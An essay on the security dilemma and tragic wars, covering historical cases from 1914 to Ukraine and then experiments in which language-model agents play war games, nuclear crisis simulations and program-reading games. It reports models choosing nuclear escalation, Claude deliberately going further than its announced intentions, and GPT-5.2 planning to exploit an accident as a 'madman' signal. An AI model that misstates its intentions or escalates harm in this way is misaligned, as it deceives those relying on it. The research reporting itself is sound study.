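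The quarrel that started the war fits the tragic reading least well. After a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June, Austria-Hungary decided to crush Serbia, and Germany promised its support although it knew that Russia might fight. Serbian nationalists wanted Bosnia, which Austria ruled, and Serbian officers had helped to arm the assassins. Austria was also acting out of fear, since its leaders thought their empire might not survive if they did nothing. But Austria and Serbia wanted incompatible things and knew it.

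The German historian Fritz Fischer went further in the 1960s and argued that Germany was seeking dominance over Europe. His best-known evidence is a list of annexations and economic demands drawn up for the German chancellor in September 1914. It was written after the fighting began, so it is weaker evidence of what German leaders wanted in June. The case for tragedy is therefore strongest for Russia and Germany in the final week and weakest for Austria and Serbia, whose conflict led to the crisis.

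### China's entry into the Korean War

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, calls it the only serious attempt to expand communism by military means, so greed was present from the start. The war that grew out of it between China and the United States is a better candidate for a tragic war between security seekers.

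American and allied troops under the United Nations flag landed at Inchon in September and drove the North Koreans back. They then crossed the 38th parallel, the old border, and advanced towards China. According to the Wilson Center's *Chinese and American Misjudgment and the Making and Prolonging of the Korean War*, Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, explicitly warned Washington that if the advance continued, "We will intervene." According to *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007), many American officials thought he was bluffing, and some kept their old assumptions even after Chinese troops had attacked.

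On the tragic reading, each side defended itself against a threat that the other did not intend. The Truman administration had no plan to invade China, but it sent the navy into the Taiwan Strait at the start of the Korean War and intervened in Korea. *An Eye for an Eye*, a study of Chinese signalling, reports that Beijing saw both moves as strong signals of an attack on China. Chinese strategy then moved from deterring the Americans to pre-empting them.

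The American advance was also the kind of evidence that Kydd thinks rational observers should use. The United States had entered the war because it saw North Korea's invasion as Soviet-backed Communist expansion, according to an article from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). After Inchon it went beyond saving South Korea and tried to unify the peninsula rather than pass up an easy gain. Chinese leaders had good reason to trust it less, even if the conclusion that China was next was wrong. American assurances could not repair the damage, though stopping at the parallel might have prevented it.

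China's own aims are harder to read as purely defensive. Mao Zedong had assented to the North Korean invasion and told his ally not to fear the Americans because they would not start a third world war over such a small place. Allen Whiting argued in 1960 that China intervened because of the crossing of the parallel, and that American restraint could have kept it out. Some later historians think Mao was considering intervention as early as July, and that China wanted to enter early but Stalin and the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, opposed it.

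The early date weakens Whiting's argument more than it weakens the tragic reading. If Mao believed in July that war with the United States had already begun, he could have wanted to enter early out of fear. A wish to spread revolution or to show that the new China was a great power would also have made him want to enter early.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Kydd's 2005 book as a source for the view that fear and misperception were major causes of the Korean War. This view is compatible with his claim that tragic wars are rare, because China had backed the conquest of South Korea, which makes it doubtful that China was a security seeker. The war fits his account of the American side less well, because if the United States was a security seeker towards China, its attempt to unify Korea made that hard to see.

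### The Six-Day War

In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's president, Nasser, moved his army into the Sinai peninsula, asked the United Nations force there to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had said it would treat closing the straits as an act of war. On 5 June the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's planes on the ground within hours.

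Geography and air power made this close to a pure first-strike problem. Whoever attacked first could expect to win control of the air almost at once, so g and l were both large. If mutual restraint is worth 1, g is 0.9 and l is 4, a security seeker should hold back only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below about 2.4 per cent. An Israeli government that put that chance at 5 per cent would have been rational to strike, even though it thought an Egyptian attack very unlikely.

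Later Israeli statements cast doubt on how afraid the government was. Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff in 1967, said the following year that the forces Nasser had sent into Sinai were not enough for an offensive. Menachem Begin, who had sat in the wartime cabinet, said in 1982 that the Egyptian concentrations did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. Begin was then defending another war of choice, in Lebanon, so he had a reason to play down the danger of 1967. Israel also kept the West Bank and the Golan Heights, though it returned Sinai, by far the largest of its conquests, under the 1979 peace treaty.

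Few scholars would call Nasser a security seeker towards Israel. He did not accept its existence, and in late May he declared that if war came, Egypt's aim would be to destroy it. Yet he may well have wanted a political victory that summer rather than a war. If so, Israel was right that Egypt was hostile but wrong to expect an attack. Kydd's classification depends on whether the hostility was real, so the war still counts as non-tragic.

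None of Reiter's three wars is therefore a clear case of rational security seekers fighting each other. The British attack on neutral Denmark in 1807 comes closer, since Denmark wanted nothing from Britain, but Britain attacked because of Napoleon. This small sample supports Kydd's argument about wars. It can't show how many costly rivalries between security seekers stopped short of war, and the most disputed case of such a rivalry is the Cold War.

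### Soviet motives after 1945

Revisionist historians of the Cold War hold that two powers willing to compromise drove each other into hostility. Kydd disagrees in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He argues that most of the mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. In his account, the United States began by trusting its wartime ally and lost that trust as evidence accumulated.

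Jervis, Tang and Kydd all hold Stalin largely responsible, but for different reasons. Kydd blames him because he thinks Stalin would have exploited a trusting opponent. For Tang, it is enough that Stalin deliberately threatened others. Jervis allows that fear alone may have made Stalin impossible to satisfy. Kydd's model would classify a leader driven by fear in this way as greedy, which would misdescribe his motives but correctly predict his behaviour.

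Soviet control of Poland is little evidence of Stalin's motives. Germany had invaded Russia through Poland twice in thirty years, so he would have wanted it whether he sought security or expansion. Soviet conduct outside the main buffer zone offers some evidence. In 1945 and 1946 the Soviet Union demanded bases at the Turkish Straits and territory in eastern Turkey, and it kept troops in northern Iran past the agreed date for leaving, although neither country threatened it. But Stalin withdrew from Iran under pressure, and he let Finland keep its own government although he could have occupied it. Either a cautious expansionist or a fearful ruler who took whatever protection he could get at little risk might have acted this way.

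Arena points out that Kydd's models lead to essentially the same expectations as the traditional interpretation, and doubts that Kydd's history would have suffered much without them. This is a fair complaint about the evidence. Historians who blamed Stalin had reached that verdict from the documents long before Kydd's models, and the game theory explains why their verdict is plausible but adds no new facts about him.

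At the end of the Cold War, Gorbachev's concessions persuaded suspicious American officials that the Soviet Union was seeking security. But Soviet aims had changed by then, so the episode shows that a new security seeker could convince its rival of its aims, not that the Cold War had been a conflict between two security seekers since 1945.

### Russia's war on Ukraine

In a 2024 essay subtitled *How to Know When You're in a Security Dilemma*, Glaser poses a hypothetical question: would a state still behave aggressively if it were certain that its adversary sought only security? An insecure state would stop, but a greedy one would not, and the usual advice is to deter the greedy state. Glaser adds a third kind, the mixed state, which is both greedy and insecure. It would remain dangerous even if fully reassured, and it becomes more dangerous when frightened.

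Mixed states make the policy problem much worse, since restraint may encourage their greed and military strength may increase their fear. They are also easier to misread, because an observer who has correctly identified some greed will tend to attribute every hostile act to it. Kydd's two types don't capture this mix of motives. They class a mixed state as greedy, even though it would be less aggressive if it felt safer.

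Glaser thinks Russia may be a mixed state, and observers disagree widely about its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?*, published in *Foreign Policy* that July, Stephen Walt granted that NATO might have no aggressive designs on Russia. He argued that Russia was still unlikely to take such assurances at face value, and might have valid reasons to see the alliance's growth as a threat. *What Everyone Should Know About the 'Security Dilemma'* (2024), in *Current Affairs*, asks readers to imagine China forming a "defensive" alliance with Canada and Mexico, and notes that Vladimir Putin's brother died in the siege of Leningrad.

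A critic of Walt and John Mearsheimer argues on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that states choose how to interpret what others do. The critic accepts that NATO's 2008 promise of membership to Ukraine and Georgia was a mistake, but points out that Western leaders were very cautious for years about sending Ukraine weapons. In the same period, Russia annexed Crimea, fought in the Donbas and threatened its neighbours. The critic adds that if any response to insecurity counts as natural, nobody could criticise the American invasion of Iraq either.

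The point about choice is right, but it doesn't identify the motive, since a frightened state also makes choices. Better evidence comes from issues on which the two explanations make different predictions. *Plan Z* identifies four and concludes that on each the evidence is hard to reconcile with a Russia that mainly sought security. Finland offers a simple test of this kind. When it joined NATO in 2023, it more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, yet Russia responded mildly and kept its army in Ukraine. A government chiefly afraid of NATO troops near its cities should have been alarmed. Walt's side can answer that Ukraine matters more to Russian defence than Finland does, and that by 2023 Russia had few soldiers to spare. Neither answer explains why Russia annexed four more Ukrainian provinces in 2022, which made its border longer and its neighbours more hostile.

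The security argument also has a preventive version, which Posen discussed on the podcast. Ukraine's army was growing stronger with Western help, so waiting would have made an invasion harder. But even when power is shifting, a state that wants only its own territory has little reason to attack a rising neighbour unless it expects that neighbour to take something later. The most a stronger Ukraine was likely to take was Crimea and the Donbas, which Russia had seized or helped to seize in 2014. Fear of losing that territory would be real, but a security seeker would not have held it in the first place.

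*Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a forum on international relations scholarship about the war, objects to explaining the invasion only by NATO's expansion or Russia's lost status. Glaser avoids that choice with a mixed reading, in which Russia had designs on Ukraine before NATO took an interest and NATO's approach then made Russia feel less safe. He concludes that, if so, the West probably never had a good option. Giving up expansion might only have delayed the invasion, and admitting Ukraine quickly would have made Russia less secure. Offering Ukraine the prospect of membership for years without granting it may have frightened Russia while doing little to deter it.

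## How AI agents treat opponents whose aims they cannot see

Historians disagree about Stalin and Putin because they can't see what either man wanted. Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an agent's aims into its instructions (the prompt), replay the same encounter many times and record the reasoning that the model writes before each move. If these agents resemble Kydd's rational actors, a friendly act should raise their trust by about as much as Bayes' rule implies, whereas agents that resemble Jervis's leaders should read innocent acts as hostile and stick to that reading.

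The prompt is also the main difficulty, because it can introduce the aggression that the experiment then measures. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), had five models run eight simulated nations. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), all five escalated, even from a neutral start. Those models are long out of date, but later studies with stronger models also leave it unclear whether the hostility comes from the model or the prompt.

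### A security dilemma between greedy agents

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran what he calls a repeated security dilemma. In each period, two agents simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing. The game ended when either attacked or after ten periods, a limit the agents didn't know about. Three variations added a third agent, announced the ten-period limit, or let the agents send public messages. Chupilkin ran 20 games per model in each condition, 320 in all. Each model's war rates can be calculated from the averages and differences he reports.

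| Share of games ending in war | Two agents | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

The prompt ranks attacking an opponent that does nothing as the best outcome, above mutual restraint. Those are a greedy actor's preferences, so none of these wars was between security seekers, and the experiment can't show whether such actors fight each other.

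The experiment does show agents making each other's distrust reasonable. With the greedy payoffs of the one-shot game, attacking in the first period gains 1 whatever the other agent does, but loses the later periods of peace if the other agent would have held back. An agent that expects five more peaceful periods, each worth 1, should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in five chance that the other will too. GPT-5's war rate implies that each copy held back about 22 per cent of the time, if the two copies chose independently. Independent choices would produce about 26 one-sided attacks in the first column, and there were 25. An agent facing GPT-5 therefore had little to gain from restraint. In its recorded reasoning, GPT-5 justified attacking as a way to avoid the worst payoff, which is close to Posen's advice that states must assume the worst.

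In the two-agent games, 51 of the 52 wars started in the first period, and 28 of the 29 pairs that got past it stayed at peace to the end. Twenty of those 28 pairs were copies of Sonnet, which never attacked in this condition, so their peace is not evidence of learning. Among the other models, eight of the nine pairs that got past the first period kept the peace. They may have learned in the way Kydd describes, where one act of restraint persuades the other side, or agents that held back once may simply have been inclined to do so again.

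Every model went to war in every game that had a known end. Many agents reasoned backwards that attacking is the best move in the last period, so restraint in the period before it gains nothing, and so on back to the start. This argument holds for greedy actors but not for two security seekers, who do best in the last period by holding back if they expect the other to do the same.

Allowing public messages reduced the war rate from 65 to 42.5 per cent, but probably not because of their content. As Chupilkin describes the game, agents could read each other's messages only after the first period. Yet the number of wars that began in the first period fell from 51 to 33, and with messages only one war began later. The prospect of talking, or just the change to the prompt, seems to have made the agents hold back more often.

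### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

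Much of the hostility was already in the prompt. Payne made one side the aggressor in every game. The side that escalated further gained territory at the other's expense, and a large enough lead won the game. The briefings also described one leader's rival as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and the other's as an imperialist power determined to keep its hegemony. Neither side gained anything from mutual restraint, the outcome that security seekers like best.

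No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne thinks that training may make models more willing to escalate than to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The prompt is a simpler explanation for some of the games. In the alliance scenario, it included a warning that backing down would look weak and drive allies away.

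None of Payne's scenarios told agents to seek only safety. The closest was a crisis in which each side was warned that the other was about to launch a massive nuclear strike. The prompt said that national survival was at stake, not territory, and that whoever struck first would probably survive while whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In the one-shot game, this corresponds to trust near zero and l near its maximum. A rational security seeker would attack under those conditions, so escalation in this scenario is not evidence of bias.

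Even so, the models responded differently. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose full strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might cause the exchange it was trying to prevent. Claude opened by returning its forces to their original positions, and Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then escalated step by step and won. Gemini responded to a friendly act much as Kydd would expect, but territory still decided the winner, so Claude had a reason to exploit that trust.

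The forecasts give a more direct test of bias. Jervis argues that leaders typically see more hostility than there is. Gemini fits that description. On a scale where strategic nuclear war scores 1,000, it overestimated its opponents' next moves by 55 points on average, while Claude overestimated them by only 6. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points, an error more like Britain's misplaced trust in Hitler. GPT-5.2 also attributed Claude's habit of going further than announced to poor self-control, though Claude's recorded reasoning shows that it was often deliberate. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models in scenarios without a deadline.

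The most peaceful game in the tournament was between two copies of GPT-5.2. It lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing territory. The prompt hadn't asked for restraint, so it must have come from the model. Payne suspects the cause is a training method that rewards answers people rate as helpful and harmless, but he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Each pairing played only once and in a different scenario, so the contrast isn't strong evidence about either model.

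Payne also built in accidents. In 86 per cent of the games, the simulation replaced at least one chosen action with a harsher one, and only the side that had acted knew this. This resembles the private misperceptions in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, except that the side whose act looked too hostile knew about the mistake, which would help two security seekers make peace. Payne's models could have explained their accidents in public statements, but in the reasoning he quotes, they planned to exploit them. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had opened a "madman" window, because the other side might now think it capable of anything. That is sensible play for a greedy actor, and Payne's scoring rewarded it.

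### How far a friendly act changes a model's beliefs

Some researchers expect language models to learn about opponents roughly as Kydd's states do. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats them as approximately Bayesian learners in repeated games. It assumes that a model never gives zero probability to behaviour that can occur. The worst-case analysts whom Booth and Wheeler describe violate that assumption, since no evidence can change their minds.

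*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the changes in a model's beliefs about its opponent with those that Bayes' rule required. In 800 trials of repeated games, the opponent was one of two types and chose its moves accordingly. The model's changes correlated with the Bayesian ones, but the match got worse as the interaction went on. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the changes. A model that always changed its beliefs half as much as Bayes' rule required would still have a perfect correlation, but it would need far more reassurance than a rational actor.

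Other experiments suggest that the errors can be large. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines how a language model plays against simple programs, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. In almost half the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model ended with the wrong belief about its opponent. It learned to cooperate when it identified tit-for-tat correctly, but leaned towards defecting when it couldn't identify its opponent. Some of these mistakes are not errors in reasoning, because until somebody defects, a program that punishes defection looks the same as one that always cooperates.

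*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that after a single defection by its opponent, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the opponent went back to cooperating. A Bayesian would have regained trust. Suppose that security seekers cooperate nine times in ten and greedy actors three times in ten, and that a player begins 50 per cent confident that its opponent is a security seeker. One defection lowers that confidence to 12.5 per cent, but two cooperative moves in a row then raise it to 56 per cent. GPT-4 behaved more like the leaders Jervis describes, who form a fixed image of an opponent and then discount the evidence against it. However, the model is several generations old, and the same survey reports that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more forgiving than people.

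AI agents can also trust too much. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. The models were prompted to maximise their total score, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. One competitor was a program that applied Bayes' rule to its opponent's moves. When matches were long, that program grew from two copies to seven in a population of 24, while GPT-4o mini went from two to three and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two.

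When each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, GPT-4o mini still cooperated 95.7 per cent of the time and died out, while Gemini cooperated 2.2 per cent of the time and took over most of the population. The Bayesian program also died out, so good inference about opponents was not enough when matches were this short. Both language models were small even for 2025, and the result is now useful mainly as evidence that two models can draw opposite conclusions from the same prompt.

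In *Social Priors* (2026), models trained to be prosocial or antisocial played a trust game. Each model started with $10 and decided how much to send to another player, who could return some of it or keep it all. After a record of three exchanges in which the other player behaved exploitatively, both kinds of model sent nothing. After ten such exchanges, the prosocial models sent $4.30. A model that followed Bayes' rule and read each exchange in the same way would not become more trusting after seven further betrayals. Some of the $4.30 may have been generosity, though, since the amount a model sends can depend on kindness as well as trust.

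The description of the other player also mattered more than it should. After the other player had reciprocated ten times, the antisocial models sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant. Ten good exchanges should outweigh most of a difference in starting trust. Even if trustworthy players reciprocate only one and a half times as often as others, ten exchanges multiply the odds that a player is trustworthy by about 58. Trust that starts at 10 per cent then rises to about 86 per cent, and trust that starts at 50 per cent rises to 98. An observer who still sends about half as much because of a label is either interpreting the same conduct differently or treating the label itself as a reason to send less.

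### Wording and choice of model

Small changes to the text given to AI agents can greatly change the level of conflict. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wording that primed the agents for coercion made all eight escalate more, while wording that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation.

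Deadlines had a similar effect in Payne's games. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 points to 200 when the scenario set a time limit, and its share of wins rose from none to three quarters. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios. The deadlines also changed the agents' incentives as well as the wording. Whoever held more territory when time ran out won, so an agent that was behind would lose if it waited.

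The choice of model matters as much as the wording. With identical instructions, two copies of Sonnet never fought in Chupilkin's two-agent game, while two copies of GPT-5 almost always did. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude against Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, while GPT-5.2 against itself stayed far below any use of nuclear weapons. A model's behavior also varies across games. *When Agents Lie* (2026) includes a coordination game called Weakest Link, in which the lowest contribution in a group limits what everyone earns. Groups of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5.00 points, groups of Llama 4 Maverick 2.44, and groups of GPT-5.2 only 0.62. Caution could explain both of GPT-5.2's results, since a cautious player avoids both escalating and relying on others.

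Findings about a particular model therefore go out of date quickly. The Greenland game used later versions of all three model families in Payne's tournament, but it was a different game, so it can't show whether the newer versions would still behave as he found. The effects of prompts and scoring rules have recurred across models from several companies, so those findings are safer to apply to newer models.

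### An experiment with two security seekers

None of these experiments gives an agent a security seeker's payoffs and hides the opponent's type. The closest case to two players who know each other to be security seekers is the stag hunt in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), where mutual cooperation was best for both players. Models cooperated at high rates. They cooperated less when the prompt added a score showing that the two players were very dissimilar, although Claude still cooperated at least half the time when the score was zero. The other player's payoffs had not changed, so any new fear was about what that player would do, not what it wanted. This resembles the self-fulfilling fear that can make two known security seekers fight.

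A better test could repeat Yoder and Haynes's two-round human experiment with AI agents, using points instead of cents. It would keep the payoffs for each type, the six levels of first-round stakes and the three levels of trust (one third, one half and two thirds). It would also add a fourth level of trust, at which both agents are told that their opponent is certainly a security seeker.

The prompt should add as little as possible to the game. The stag-hunt prompt in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes instructions to act as a human player and to maximise one's own earnings, either of which might change a model's choices. The basic version should mention no countries, leaders or enemies and call the two actions by neutral letters. Other versions could present the same payoffs as a border crisis or add an instruction to win. Any difference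 from the basic version would measure the effect of the wording.

Researchers would also have to check that agents act on the payoffs they receive. They could pair each agent with a program that announces that it will show restraint and always does. An agent with a security seeker's payoffs should hold back, and a greedy one should attack in the last round. A model that shows restraint in both cases is acting on its own preferences, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done in Payne's games, and its peaceful conduct would be little evidence for or against Kydd's theory. The fixed number of rounds is also a useful test of reasoning, because a model that attacks a known security seeker when the end is near has applied the Prisoner's Dilemma argument to a game where it doesn't hold.

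To measure learning, the researchers would ask each agent how much it trusts its opponent, once before the first round and again after it sees the opponent's move. Asking may change how an agent plays, so half the games should omit the questions. The method in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) would help measure what a model expects of others before the prompt gives it any odds.

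Under Bayes' rule, how much trust should change depends on how often each type of agent shows restraint in the games. Suppose that trust starts at one third, and that 80 per cent of security seekers and 20 per cent of greedy agents show restraint in the first round. Trust should then rise to 67 per cent after restraint and fall to 11 per cent after an attack. Agents whose trust stayed close to both figures would be learning as Kydd assumes. If their trust fell to 11 per cent after an attack but rose only to 45 per cent after restraint, they would share the bias that Jervis attributes to leaders, and two security seekers would often fail to reassure each other.

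If each player has a one-in-three chance of being a security seeker, only one pair in nine consists of two security seekers, so a hundred such pairs require 900 games. A hundred such pairs at every combination of the four levels of trust and six levels of stakes would take 9,750 games, or 39,000 decisions per model. That is not many more than Payne and Alloui-Cros collected, and it would be enough to estimate each rate of conflict to within about ten percentage points.

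A later version could test Kydd's claim that a state's treatment of third parties reveals its aims. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) has a suitable set-up. One agent can pay to punish a player who cheated somebody else, and another agent knows about the punishment when it decides, in a trust game, how much to entrust to the punisher. Replacing the trust game with the two-round game would show whether such conduct can reassure an opponent when a direct gesture would be too dangerous.

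## Whether AI agents can prove their aims to one another

In the experiment proposed above, an agent can learn about its opponent only from the opponent's moves. AI agents may sometimes have other ways to learn. Because an agent is software, another agent could read its code before dealing with it, run a copy to see what it would do, or find out that both share a design. Foreign governments could not examine Stalin in these ways. If these methods work, security-seeking AI agents could reassure one another at less risk than Kydd's states can.

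Most of the theory concerns conduct rather than aims. A security seeker doesn't need to know what its opponent wants if it can be sure the opponent will show restraint.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analyzed the hardest case, a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two greedy actors. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and a computer runs both. Because a program is also a file, another program can read it. Tennenholtz's program compares its own file with the opponent's, then shows restraint if the two are identical and attacks otherwise.

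Suppose both players have the greedy payoffs from the one-shot game. If both submit this program, the files match, so both show restraint and each gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the files don't match, so the opponent attacks and that player gets 0 at best. Neither gains by switching, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even between greedy actors. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

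Kydd advises outsiders who see two states fight to suspect that one of them is greedy. But if greedy agents can also keep the peace by reading each other's code, a fight between AI agents is weaker evidence of greed, because their programs may simply have failed to recognise each other.

Tennenholtz's program fails in this way very easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to the other program, such as an added comment, is enough to make it attack. If two developers both wanted peace but wrote the same program in slightly different styles, their agents would fight each other.

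### Proof in place of matching

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that relies on proof instead of checking whether its opponent's code matches its own. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will show restraint towards it, and shows restraint itself only if it finds one. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as the logical system it uses proves only true statements.

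The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each holds back only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. Mutual attack looks as consistent as mutual restraint. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, determines which one happens. Let X be the statement that both FairBots hold back.

1. If a proof of X existed, it would yield a proof that each FairBot shows restraint.
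2. Each FairBot would then find the proof about the other and hold back, so X would be true.
3. Anyone can establish the first two steps from the code alone, so the logical system can prove that if X has a proof, X is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. X therefore has a proof, both programs find it, and both hold back.

The two FairBots need not be identical. They can use different programming languages and even, within limits, different logical systems.

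FairBot also refrains from attacking a program that never attacks. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and propose a second program, PrudentBot, which refrains only if it can also prove that its opponent would attack a program that always attacks. PrudentBot keeps the peace with FairBot and with itself, but it attacks the harmless program. Their objection to FairBot assumes greedy payoffs. A security seeker gets 2 from peace with a harmless program and 1 from exploiting it, so it has no reason to prefer PrudentBot.

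An observer could therefore learn something about an owner's aims by checking what the owner's program would do to a defenceless opponent. Kydd makes the same argument about weak neighbours, but here the observer can run the test at once, without waiting for one to appear. A greedy owner can still submit FairBot to look harmless, and gives up little by doing so if defenceless opponents are rare.

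Real programs have to stop searching for a proof at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of FairBot that attacks unless it finds a proof, below a certain length, that its opponent will hold back. This follows Posen's advice to assume the worst. The paper matches this program against one that holds back unless it finds a proof that its opponent will attack.

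When the suspicious program meets the trusting one, it attacks and the trusting one holds back, whatever the limit on length. Swapping "restraint" and "attack" throughout turns either program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. Nobody can exploit the suspicious program, so it must be the one that attacks. If both owners were security seekers, they would get 1 and −1 instead of 2 each. This is a tragic conflict between agents that can read all of each other's code, and it doesn't result from an error in either program. The owners could have avoided it only by agreeing beforehand how their programs should treat an opponent they can prove nothing about.

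Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving things about each other. If each always simulated the other, the simulations would never end. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a solution by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. With a small probability, his program shows restraint without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. If the probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about 20 steps on average, and the restraint at the end is copied back to the start. A greedy actor that always attacks this program can expect a payoff of 0.1, compared with 1 for submitting the same program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that such programs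 treat two opponents alike if they act alike, so adding a comment to an opponent's code doesn't change how it is treated.

### Revealing secrets on conditions

An agent that lets others inspect it may reveal more than it means to. Di Giovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries that may go to war over territory. The first offers a division of the territory, and if the second refuses, they fight. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is strong or weak.

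Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and the second country would win 70 per cent of the time if strong and 30 per cent if weak. A strong country refuses anything below 0.6, while a weak one accepts 0.2. If the first country thinks strength and weakness equally likely, offering 0.6 leaves it 0.4 for certain. Offering 0.2 leaves it 0.8 if the second country is weak and leads to a war worth 0.2 to it if the second country is strong, an average of 0.5. So it offers 0.2, and if the second country is strong, they fight.

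Inspectors could confirm that a strong country's army is strong, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Its rival could then make a sneak attack there. Without that knowledge the rival doesn't dare attack, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war follows. Montgomery's objection to reassurance is similar, since a gesture that convinces a rival also exposes the state to attack.

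Di Giovanni and Clifton let each side submit a program that determines both what to reveal and how to act, depending on the other side's program. The second country's program could admit the inspectors only if the first country's program will offer 0.7 to a strong opponent and leave the weak point alone. If the second country is strong, it then gets 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it can expect from war, and the first country gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. If the first country's program doesn't meet the conditions, the first country learns nothing.

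The two countries want the same territory, so they are greedy on that issue, and their private information is about strength. The theorem covers any private information, however, including an agent's type. An agent might let another inspect it to confirm that it is a security seeker, on condition that the inspector ignores any passwords or security holes it finds. That would remove much of the danger Montgomery describes. But the theorem assumes that nobody can disclose a false type, and it is much less clear how inspectors would check an agent's aims than how they would count an army.

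Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment. The copies would read each other's code and report only the results, and the environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out information its opponent had refused to disclose. They acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for this scheme. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and adds that in the Prisoner's Dilemma no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation.

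Security seekers need less than proof of each other's aims. If one visibly and irrevocably commits to restraint, another gets 2 from restraint and 1 from attack, so it holds back too. With trust t, the commitment is worth 3t − 1 to the agent that makes it, compared with 0 if both sides would otherwise attack. Committing is therefore worthwhile when trust is above one third, whereas the one-shot game requires trust above one half. If being attacked by surprise is four times as bad as peace is good, the commitment lowers the required trust much less, from 89 to 80 per cent.

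### What language models do with readable code

Schemes in which agents read each other's programs work only if the agents can understand a program well enough to predict what it will do. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' programs.

Language models do better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and the revealing class names, and was still right 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Newer models probably make fewer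 errors.

With an error rate of 12 per cent, about 23 per cent of meetings between two security seekers would still end in conflict in the earlier calculation with noisy readings and 80 per cent security seekers. That figure assumes that models misread peaceful and hostile programs equally often. It may be too high for agents that want to be understood, because they can write simple programs.

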